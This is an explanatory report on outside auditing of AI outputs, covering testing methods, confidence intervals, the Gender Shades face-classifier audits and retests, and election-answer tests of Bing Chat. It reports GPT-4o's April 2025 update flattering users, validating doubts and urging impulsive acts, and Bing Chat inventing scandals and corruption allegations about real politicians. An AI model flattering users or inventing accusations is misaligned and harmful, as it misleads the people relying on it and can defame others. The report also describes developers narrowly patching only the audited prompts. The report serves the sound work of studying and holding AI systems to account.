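# Outside monitoring of AI outputs: who does it and when it leads developers to improve

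## Who tests AI outputs from outside, how they do it, and what counts as influence

External monitors of AI test what AI systems produce, such as a chatbot's answer, an image, a score for a job applicant or a label on a photograph, and publish the results. They neither work for the company that built the system, called the developer, nor act for a government. They can publish the faults they find, but only the developer can change the system, and it may choose not to.

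Outside testing of algorithms draws on an older method for studying discrimination. Social scientists would send two testers, alike in nearly everything but (say) ethnicity, to the same landlord and record whether the landlord treated them differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how Christian Sandvig and other researchers proposed in 2014 to test algorithms in a similar way. *Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026) is a book-length guide to the practice.

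An audit is a structured test against a stated standard, with a documented method, though people in the field disagree about whose work counts as one. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight* that, by convention, a company can audit its own products, a customer can audit a supplier, or a nominally independent body can audit under agreed standards. A newspaper investigation fits none of these categories, but Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count it as an audit if it assesses a specific system in order to hold someone to account. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, call audits "adversarial" when the system's maker did not commission them.

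### The monitors

University researchers have left the largest written record of outside testing. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, nearly all from computing conferences. Academics want publishable findings, and only sometimes want a particular company to take a specific action. Among studies of specific products and models, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability". Universities and research grants pay for much of the work, but many prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually examining their own employers' systems.

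Journalists start from tips and want a story that holds up. The best-known newsrooms doing this work, ProPublica and The Markup in the United States, have depended on foundations and private donors. Proof News, a smaller nonprofit newsroom, names everyone who gives it $5,000 or more in a year. Fact-checkers do similar work, but some are businesses. NewsGuard, for example, is a company that tests the leading chatbots against its database of false claims in the news.

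Campaigning groups want to change a law or stop a practice, and they choose their targets accordingly. AI Forensics, which Claudio Agosti and Marc Faddoul founded in 2021, grew out of a project that Agosti had started five years earlier with help from Italian hacktivists. Its stated aim is to help shape and enforce regulation. Other nonprofits, such as Epoch AI, mostly measure AI systems rather than campaign. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. An organisation with a donor that large can afford thorough testing but would be in serious trouble if the donor lost interest.

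Paid auditors often sell their testing to the company being tested. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges the organisations it works with to avoid subsidising private firms. This policy is reasonable, but it makes the tested company a customer. A contract can give an auditor access that no one else gets, but the customer may then decide what the auditor examines and which findings are published. For this reason, Birhane and colleagues class such auditors as internal, even when they work for a separate firm.

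Ordinary users, who want a product that works, also test AI outputs. They have no funding or protocol, and they see only what the app shows them. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and that many people will type things no test script covers.

### Access

Nearly all of these people have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. This includes both someone typing into a chatbot and a researcher whose software sends ten thousand questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs use a model directly. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). The tester can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

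*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two more kinds of access. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access means access to background material: training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

Black-box access is enough to show that a system did something. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum any audit needs, because it yields evidence about the actual system and queries to an AI are easy to repeat. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, goes further in mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that auditors should test whether an algorithm harms people, give up trying to understand how it "thinks", and leave the repairs to engineers.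 But black-box access is poorly suited to showing that a fault is absent, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. How much access an audit needs remains in dispute.

An API and an app can behave differently even when they use the same model, because the developer may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the app. Testing through the API is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it may miss what the public sees. Published source code can also give an incomplete picture. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that the social network X had released for its recommendation system, and found that the release left out the ranking models and the live settings. The audit could establish that certain mechanisms existed in the code, but not whether any of them was switched on.

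### How the tests work

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) sorted 62 academic audits by method. Thirty gathered outputs with automated queries, 16 recruited real users, 12 used simulated users and four read the code. Most of the audits studied search engines and advertising, but the methods also work for chatbots, with some changes.

Chatbot tests usually follow a script. The tester picks questions or claims with known answers, writes one or more prompts for each, gives every prompt to every chatbot in a fresh conversation, saves the replies with the date and the model's name, and grades them. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* tests each model on ten false claims a month, using 30 prompts, one per claim for each of three personas. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the personas: an innocent user, an ideologue who asks leading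 questions, and a foreign propagandist who wants the chatbot to write copy.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can pass a test prompt once and fail it the next time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much repeating each prompt helps when the questions are pass-or-fail and their difficulty is evenly spread. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

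When a system tailors its output to the person, a script is not enough, so testers build simulated accounts, known as sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual method. Researchers choose a question, then design user profiles and a series of actions for each. Bots or hired people carry out the actions, and the researchers record and compare what the platform shows each account. For example, two accounts that differ only in stated age might watch the same videos. The method's weakness is that the accounts don't fully resemble real users. Le Merrer (2026) notes that YouTube's recommender uses thousands of input features, and a sock puppet supplies only a fraction of them.

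Instead of prompting a system, a tester can collect outputs that are already public, such as images a chatbot has posted on a social network in reply to users. These outputs come from real use, but the tester did not choose the inputs and cannot see the outputs that stayed private. The tester may therefore have a reliable count of bad public outputs but can only guess how often the system produces them. Data donation, in which volunteers share what a system shows them, gets closer to private use, though the volunteers are not a random sample of users. For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup recruited people to share what Facebook showed them and used the results to investigate discriminatory advertising.

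In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts give each chatbot response one of three labels. A "debunk" refutes the false claim, a "non-response" neither repeats nor refutes it, and "misinformation" repeats it, even if the chatbot adds a caution. A chatbot that declined all 30 prompts would score zero for misinformation but would also inform nobody, so the misinformation rate means little without the non-response rate.

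Graders also disagree. When Bandy and a second reader independently sorted a dozen of the audit studies into four categories of bad behaviour, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences and Bandy revised the categories, they agreed completely on another dozen.

### Sampling error

Suppose a chatbot fails 10 of 30 prompts. Its failure rate in the test is 33%, but the tester wants the rate over all the prompts of that kind that might have gone into the script. For an observed rate p and n prompts, the Wilson interval gives a range:

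(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at one third and n at 30, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%, so the test cannot distinguish a chatbot that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 50% of the time.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), is unreliable for tests this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a chatbot passes all 30 prompts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval still includes failure rates of up to about 11%.

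All of this assumes 30 independent prompts, and a script with ten claims in three wordings does not have them. A chatbot that gets a claim wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in the others. If ρ is the correlation between answers about the same claim and m the number of prompts per claim, the effective sample shrinks to n ÷ (1 + (m−1)ρ):

| Correlation within a claim | Effective number of prompts | 95% interval for 10 failures in 30 |
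|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 19% to 51% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15% to 58% |
| 1 | 10 | 13% to 63% |

Even on a large reading-comprehension test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

League tables can also show differences that are due to chance. Ranking ten chatbots involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those comparisons would still show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free statistics tool, corrects for all the pairs together, including any that a tester might leave out of the report.

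A confidence interval also doesn't account for how the prompts were chosen. Monitors rightly pick hard cases, so a 33% failure rate on ten currently circulating falsehoods is not the failure rate of ordinary conversations. Sometimes the sample size hardly matters. In 2015 a single result, in which Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, brought wide publicity and a quick response from the company. One example is enough to prove that a fault exists, but monitors need a sample to estimate how common it is and a second sample to check whether it has become rarer.

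### From detection to change

For a monitor to improve a product, someone must detect a fault and publish it, the company must respond, and a later test must then confirm that the outputs changed. Kun describes a similar chain, from a request for explanation through judgment and sanction to an update of the AI, and separates the update from the sanction because punishing a company does not by itself help its users. Kun also writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Outside monitors have few sanctions of their own beyond embarrassment.

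A company may respond to a report by announcing a fix and not delivering it, or by delivering a narrow fix that removes the reported examples but leaves similar faults in place. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on exactly those cases. A careful retest therefore uses both old and new prompts. Reusing the old prompts gives a cleaner comparison, because a question that was hard the first time is usually hard the second time and the difficulty cancels out. However, a narrow fix is most likely to look like a broad improvement on those prompts. New prompts avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

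Even a verified change need not be the monitor's doing. Say the chatbot that failed 10 prompts out of 30 in January fails 5 out of 30 in June. Treated as two independent samples, these results fit anything from a 37-point improvement to a 5-point deterioration, so the error rate may not have moved at all. If it did move, there are plenty of other candidates for the cause:

- Developers change their models all the time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within a year of its launch, all under one name. X's chief executive said in 2023 that its algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours.
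- Newer models tend to make fewer errors of many kinds, whether or not anybody complained.
- The surrounding material shifts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), an attempt to repeat earlier studies, warns that audits begun a few days apart can differ merely because different videos have become popular.
- Monitors publish their most striking results, and a score that was unusually bad partly through bad luck will tend to look better next time.

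A comparison group deals with some of this. Suppose a report names one company, whose error rate then falls from 40% to 20%, while similar companies that the report did not name go from 40% to 28% over the same months. Twelve points of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, which leaves eight that the report might explain. The follow-up to the Gender Shades study, which retested face-analysis software, used only part of this design. It compared the companies named in the first study with two that the first study had not covered, so it had no earlier figures for those two. Even the full design assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the report. It can also underestimate the report's effect, because the unnamed companies see the news coverage too and may quietly fix the same fault.

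Monitors can add a second comparison by publishing half of their prompts and withholding the rest. If results improve only on the published half, the developer has patched those examples, evidently after reading the report. If results improve on both halves, either the developer made a broad fix or the whole model got better, and monitors can tell which only by looking at other companies.

NewsGuard states that its testing cuts failures "by two thirds or more" but gives no comparison group. Even if failures did fall that much, a good deal of the drop might have happened without NewsGuard.

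### A quick reversal: ChatGPT in April 2025

Occasionally the sequence is so short that drift can hardly explain it. On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable", according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout finished on Friday, and the company watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

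OpenAI's own automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns.

OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", and the user reports very likely hastened the reversal. It is harder to say by how much, because the company was watching its internal signals on the same days. The fault was also unusually easy to undo, since the old version was ready to restore. Users had also contributed to the fault, because the update added a training signal drawn from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes favoured agreeable answers.

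### How often audits lead to change

Reviews of the field offer limited evidence on outside testing of AI outputs and its influence. Bandy's 2021 review is now mostly a record of what auditors studied before chatbots. Almost half of its 62 studies examined Google, 25 concerned search, and only one tested a public-facing language system for discrimination. Bandy catalogued the faults auditors found but did not tally how companies responded.

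Birhane and colleagues did look at consequences and concluded that concrete impact was "fairly uncommon", even by a generous standard under which press coverage of a neglected harm could count. The effect of academic work was often unclear, at least at the time of publication, and the effect of consultancies' work was mostly unclear or unstated. Journalism had the best record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement that stopped Facebook using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Audits with specific targets and demands seemed to do better than diffuse ones, whoever ran them.

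Several of these successes, however, needed state action and not just publicity. The Facebook settlement was with the US Department of Justice. The American Civil Liberties Union stopped algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho with a court injunction. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product from O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, but said it would change its practices only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

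Birhane and colleagues give no success rate, and their sample could not support one. They searched systematically for academic studies but picked prominent newsrooms and campaign groups as examples, so journalism's lead may partly reflect the work of two very good newsrooms rather than journalism in general.

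## Face analysis software: the Gender Shades audit and the retest of five companies

One author of the 2018 Gender Shades audit later helped retest the same products on the same photographs, and the retest measured what had changed. The products were gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face female or male. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, sold them to software developers through APIs, bundled with other tools for analysing faces.

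MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* describes how the project began by chance, when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was working on an art installation that used commercial face software to follow people's head movements. The software worked so poorly on darker skin that the team had to rely on a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it. Buolamwini, who is Black, then ran a photograph of herself through four online demos. Two found no face and two got her gender wrong, according to the project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*.

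### Testing three classifiers in 2017

Published accuracy figures did not reveal this, because the usual test photographs showed mostly white men. One standard set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and one system's score of 97.35% on it was not broken down by race or gender. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked two newer sets. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one, though it came from a US government project that aimed for geographic diversity, and 86.2% of the other.

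They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their members are public figures whose portraits carry few restrictions on reuse. A dermatologist rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin tones. The finished set was 21% darker women, 25% darker men, 23% lighter women and 30% lighter men.

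In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through all three classifiers. These are the shares of each group that got the wrong label:

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls its error rate one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means something else. But the group figures add up to the totals only if they are plain shares of faces mislabelled.)

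Two of the classifiers did only slightly better than chance on women with type VI skin, with error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, according to MIT News. The overall figures showed little of this. Darker women were a fifth of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of each classifier's errors.

The set included about 270 darker women, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for darker women (95% interval roughly 16% to 26%) and 1.7% for lighter women. Photo quality is a better objection, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru addressed it by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the 437 members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker South African women wrong and made no other mistakes. The other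 two classifiers got about a third of these women wrong. The subset contained only about 27 lighter women, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence, but the pattern matched the full set. They didn't claim that skin tone alone was responsible. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of looking feminine that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

### Private notice, then names

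Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies about their findings before publishing them, much as computer security researchers do. A researcher who finds a security hole reports it privately to the software's maker, who gets a fixed period to confirm and repair it. The researcher then publishes the finding, whether or not the repair is ready, along with any response from the maker. Reporting privately first gives the maker time to fix the hole before attackers learn of it, and the deadline stops the maker from burying the report. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) proposes "coordinated bias disclosure" as the equivalent for AI.

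The analogy is imperfect because nobody is waiting to exploit a biased gender classifier. Secrecy therefore protects the public less, and the errors continue to affect people during the company's grace period. The better argument for private notice is that it lets a company check the findings and prepare a fix, and perhaps makes it less hostile to the auditors.

The three companies received the paper, with all company names removed, on 19 December 2017 according to the retest paper, or 22 December according to MIT Media Lab. *The New York Times* published the results with the companies named on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference on 24 February, together with IBM's figures for its updated service. IBM had replied that it had already spent nine months on a new version with different training data. Microsoft said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. Face++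 had not replied by 6 February.

### The retest of August 2018

All three companies released new versions by the end of June. On 21 August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference, in percentage points, between a company's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

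| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.37 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, far more than chance could produce, and error did not rise for any other group. The rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and stayed there. Overall error fell by 5.7 points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Their overall error rates, 8.66% and 6.60%, were about the same as those of the named companies the year before.

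The retest's scoring left out any face that the software failed to detect. If the software couldn't find a dark face at all, as had happened with Buolamwini's, that failure would not count toward its error rate.

IBM's figures show how much such choices matter. IBM tested its new version on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women. The retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only predictions in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted whichever label got the higher score, regardless of confidence.

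Both figures can come from one product. In a hypothetical test on photos of 100 darker-skinned women, a classifier gives high confidence scores to 60 photos and gets two of them wrong. It gets 15 of the other 40 wrong. Its error rate is 17% for all 100 photos and 3.3% for the high-confidence ones. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded more darker-skinned women than people in any other group.

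Counting only confident answers is reasonable if customers send the doubtful faces to a person and the company says how many there are. But the result shouldn't be compared with a 2017 figure that counted every face. IBM announced that it had cut its error rate "by nearly tenfold", as The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reported. It appears to have made that comparison, since 34.7% divided by 3.46% is almost exactly ten. The error rate halved when counted the same way in both years. Microsoft's claim of reductions of "up to 20 times" for people with darker skin is better supported. The retest found a roughly fourteenfold fall for darker women, though that ratio is very rough because only about four mistakes were left to count.

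### How much credit the audit deserves

According to the retest paper, IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice of 19 December, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Microsoft announced its update on 26 June 2018, which matches the paper's count. IBM's new version came only two weeks after the *New York Times* article.

IBM had begun work on its new model long before it replied to the audit. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months, using half a million images and a different neural network. "The model isn't specifically a response to her paper," Puri said, though he added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark. Nine months before its reply, in the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru were still running their tests. The audit therefore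 can't have started IBM's project, though it may well have influenced what IBM checked before release and how prominently it publicized the result.

The case that the audit had influence is stronger for Microsoft. Its update came four and a half months after the publicity, and both Microsoft and IBM mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. But Microsoft also said in its first reply that improvements were under way, and by then Timnit Gebru, the audit's second author, had a research post at Microsoft. Gebru had done the work as a graduate student at Stanford, and there is no sign that the new job affected the results, but it gave the audit a route into Microsoft that outside critics normally lack.

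Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 figures, so they may also have been improving from a worse start, but their retest results limit how quickly. If Amazon had halved its error rate for darker women, as IBM did, its rate would have started at about 64%, which is worse than guessing. Kairos would have started at about 46%, which is just possible. Neither company could have matched the proportional falls at Microsoft or Face++, because its starting error rate would have had to exceed 100%. The industry as a whole was therefore not improving as fast as those two companies.

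This comparison suggests that naming made the difference but doesn't establish it. Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the comparison companies at random. They picked Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly discussed the first audit. The audit had therefore already influenced Kairos somewhat, which would make the comparison understate the effect of naming. Amazon was publicly more relaxed about the technology's flaws than the other companies, and that attitude may have had more to do with its slow progress than its absence from the list did. Size doesn't explain the slow progress, because Amazon is as large as the biggest of the named companies.

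### Competition between named companies

Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the audit's success to naming several competitors at once. If an audit hides the companies' names, customers and reporters do not know which ones to press. An audit of a single company can embarrass it, but adds no pressure to fix the fault before a rival does. When three competitors appear in the same table, each can expect to look worse if another improves first. A table is also easier for a newspaper to report.

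The theory is plausible, and the timing fits it loosely. Face++ never answered the auditors, at least not in English, yet it cut its error for darker women by more percentage points than any other company. Its new version appeared one day after Microsoft's, too soon to have been copied, so Face++ must have had it nearly ready, whether because of the audit, because of its rivals or because an update was due. In the same week, on 27 June, IBM promised to release a dataset of over a million faces to reduce bias (Mojsilovic and Smith, 2018, *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*). The companies were evidently all paying attention to the subject. But embarrassment alone would have produced much the same record, and separating its effect from that of competition would take an experiment in which auditors named some companies alone and others in groups.

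Amazon's results come closer to testing whether naming a company leads it to improve. The retest paper named Amazon in January 2019, with the worst result of the five companies. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, and found that Amazon had almost closed its gap on gender by October 2019. Amazon labelled 99.75% of faces correctly, with a gap of half a point between groups. Clarifai's gap was 19.1 points, much like those of the companies in the original audit. This comparison is the best evidence in the case because Amazon improved after an audit named it, while Clarifai, which no audit had named, was still doing badly.

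It has two weaknesses. The photographs had changed, so Amazon's scores before and after are not strictly comparable, and by autumn 2019 the audits were only part of the pressure on Amazon. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) lists letters from the Congressional Black Caucus, civil rights groups, shareholders and AI researchers, as well as protests by Amazon employees. The shareholders' letter cited Gender Shades, so some of this pressure came indirectly from the audit.

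### Other faces and other tasks

The named companies could have tuned their products to the parliamentary portraits. According to the retest paper, none of them had received the portraits before August 2018, but the original paper described the set well enough for anyone to rebuild it, as IBM did.

The *Saving Face* audit used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities from each of the four groups. Microsoft's gap in gender classification was 0.25 percentage points, or one photograph in 400, so its improvement carried over to faces outside the parliamentary set. However, all three companies also sold tools for recognising celebrities, and Microsoft's correctly identified the person in 98.7% of these photographs. Familiarity with the faces can't fully explain Microsoft's result, because Clarifai's tool identified 95% correctly and its gender classifier still did badly.

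The gaps on other tasks were much less encouraging. These are the differences, in points, between the best-served and worst-served groups:

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age, to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Celebrity's name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smiling or not | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

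On age, both previously audited companies did worst on darker women, by nearly 30 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the task that the audit measured. The improvement would then extend to new faces but not to other tasks.

The figures are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. Nobody had measured the age gap in 2017, so it may have been larger then. Clarifai, which had never been audited, had the smallest age gap of the three, though its age estimates were right only 55% of the time overall. The celebrities' ages also differed between groups. Lighter women averaged 32 and darker women 37, which could explain some of Microsoft's gap, since it was between those two groups. This is a weaker explanation for Amazon's gap, which was between darker women and lighter men, because lighter men averaged 39, closer to the darker women's average.

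In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 algorithms that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and African American women regularly had the highest rates. This kind of identification matters more than gender labeling to someone the police might wrongly suspect. The tests covered most of the industry, so they don't measure how the audit affected the companies it named. They do show that the much better gender scores of 2018 did not indicate how well face software in general worked for darker-skinned people.

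These tests could not help everyone, because every set used only two genders, assigned from outward signs such as names, titles and appearance, or from existing records. Uber's face checks had locked transgender drivers out of their accounts, and a classifier can score perfectly on the parliamentary portraits and still fail transgender people completely. Raji and colleagues question whether gender classification is worth improving at all, since it can do harm even when the label is correct.

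### Side effects and the 2020 withdrawals

The companies mostly described bias as a shortage of varied photographs, which raised the question of where to get more. VentureBeat's *IBM releases Diversity in Faces* welcomed the company's new dataset as progress on the problem. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr under licences that allowed reuse, but neither the people in them nor the people who uploaded them had agreed to take part in face recognition research. The dataset appeared in January 2019, too late to explain the August 2018 results. The auditors had a milder problem with consent. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the 80 celebrities in their set never consented either, and that balancing the set exposed Black celebrities more because there were fewer to choose from.

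Naming a company can also make it harder to retest. IBM removed face recognition from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the retest had named it. These changes may have kept some developers from using a flawed product, but they also shut out auditors with small budgets, while large customers could keep using the software.

Lower error rates were never Buolamwini's only aim. MIT Media Lab quotes her warning that even flawless face analysis could serve authoritarian governments, and in May 2019 she asked Congress to halt further police adoption of face recognition until regulation was in place. Several bills of that period would have made audits such as Gender Shades a condition for approving the technology. Raji and colleagues objected that an audit can expose a fault but can't certify that a product is safe to use.

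In June 2020 all three large American companies pulled back from selling face recognition to police. Amazon paused police use for at least a year, Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law, and IBM left the market. Reporters gave the audit some of the credit, and a *Quartz* article that MIT News cites traced IBM's decision to Gender Shades. But the companies acted during nationwide protests for racial equity, more than two years after the audit and several months after the government's own damning results. The research gave them a reason they could state publicly, but the protests explain much better why they all acted in the same month.

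IBM's classifier was still mislabelling 17% of darker women in August 2018. After IBM's departure, its API was no longer available, so outsiders could not check whether the classifier had improved.

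## Chatbot answers about elections, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots are harder to retest than face classifiers because their answers vary between attempts and they can decline to answer. Outside groups testing chatbots on elections have run into both problems since 2023.

### Bing Chat and three elections in 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, in February 2023. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with Bing's search engine, so it could answer from current web pages and cite them. That autumn, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, tested its answers about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October and the Swiss federal election on 22 October (AlgorithmWatch, *Generative AI and elections*, 2023).

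Political scientists, computer scientists and local journalists helped write questions that voters might ask about candidates, polls, party positions and how to vote. Automated browsers, set up to look like visitors in Germany or Switzerland, put the questions to the public website with its default settings. The groups had written 3,515 prompts, but Bing's CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated visitors) and frequent changes to its page cut that to 867. Between 21 August and 2 October the browsers collected 5,759 answers, and 13 people graded 1,374 of them.

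An answer with any false information counted as a factual error. An answer without errors counted as evasive if the chatbot refused, changed the subject, disputed the question or added a disclaimer. The rest counted as accurate.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among non-evasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
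| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

When Bing Chat gave a straight answer, it was wrong about equally often in French and German. Its overall error rate was lower in French because it evaded most of the French questions. It did best in English, which is not an official language in either country. Some of the difference between languages may come from the questions, because the groups asked in French only about the Swiss election, where candidates vary by canton.

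Many errors were hard to spot without local knowledge. The chatbot often named Volker Bouffier, who had retired from politics more than a year before, as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse. It also falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking a lobby group's money to promote cannabis legalisation. Asked 13 times who was running in Hesse, it was right about a fifth of the time. It got the candidates wrong on 21 August, right on 24 August and wrong again a week later. Answers to the questions the groups repeated daily did not improve as the elections approached.

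Bing Chat's evasions followed no sensible pattern. It often failed to name the candidates standing in a particular canton, although their names are public record, and it sometimes invented a scandal when it could have said that it had found none.

### What Microsoft corrected

In early October, before publishing its first results, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six German prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had made "significant improvements" and "corrected some of the answers the report cites as examples", and that the chatbot now drew on the top search results. It also recommended a stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive subjects, but left "Balanced" as the default.

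In November researchers reran those six prompts by hand, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. They reported these changes:

| Subject | Before the notice | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Polls in Bavaria | Figures wholly or partly wrong | Correct in two answers |
| A scandal over an antisemitic leaflet, involving Bavaria's deputy premier | False accounts of the leaflet | Short, correct answers; a refusal on a prompt Microsoft had not seen |
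| Telegram channels for election news | Four recommendations, three of them extremist or leaning that way | The same refusal three times |
| Corruption allegations against a politician | Mostly invented | Invented in two answers out of three |
| Swiss candidates by canton | Frequently wrong | Still frequently wrong |

The fix Microsoft described in its reply was narrow, and the results seem consistent with that. The Telegram refusals came in English although the researchers had asked in German, which suggests that Microsoft added a filter rather than improved the search. The poll result is weaker evidence, because Bing Chat had answered the Bavarian poll question correctly three times out of 12 before the notice. At that rate, it would get two in a row right by chance about one time in 16. The elections were also over by November, and the web pages that the chatbot drew on had changed. For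 example, one source it now cited in answers about corruption was AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's mistakes.

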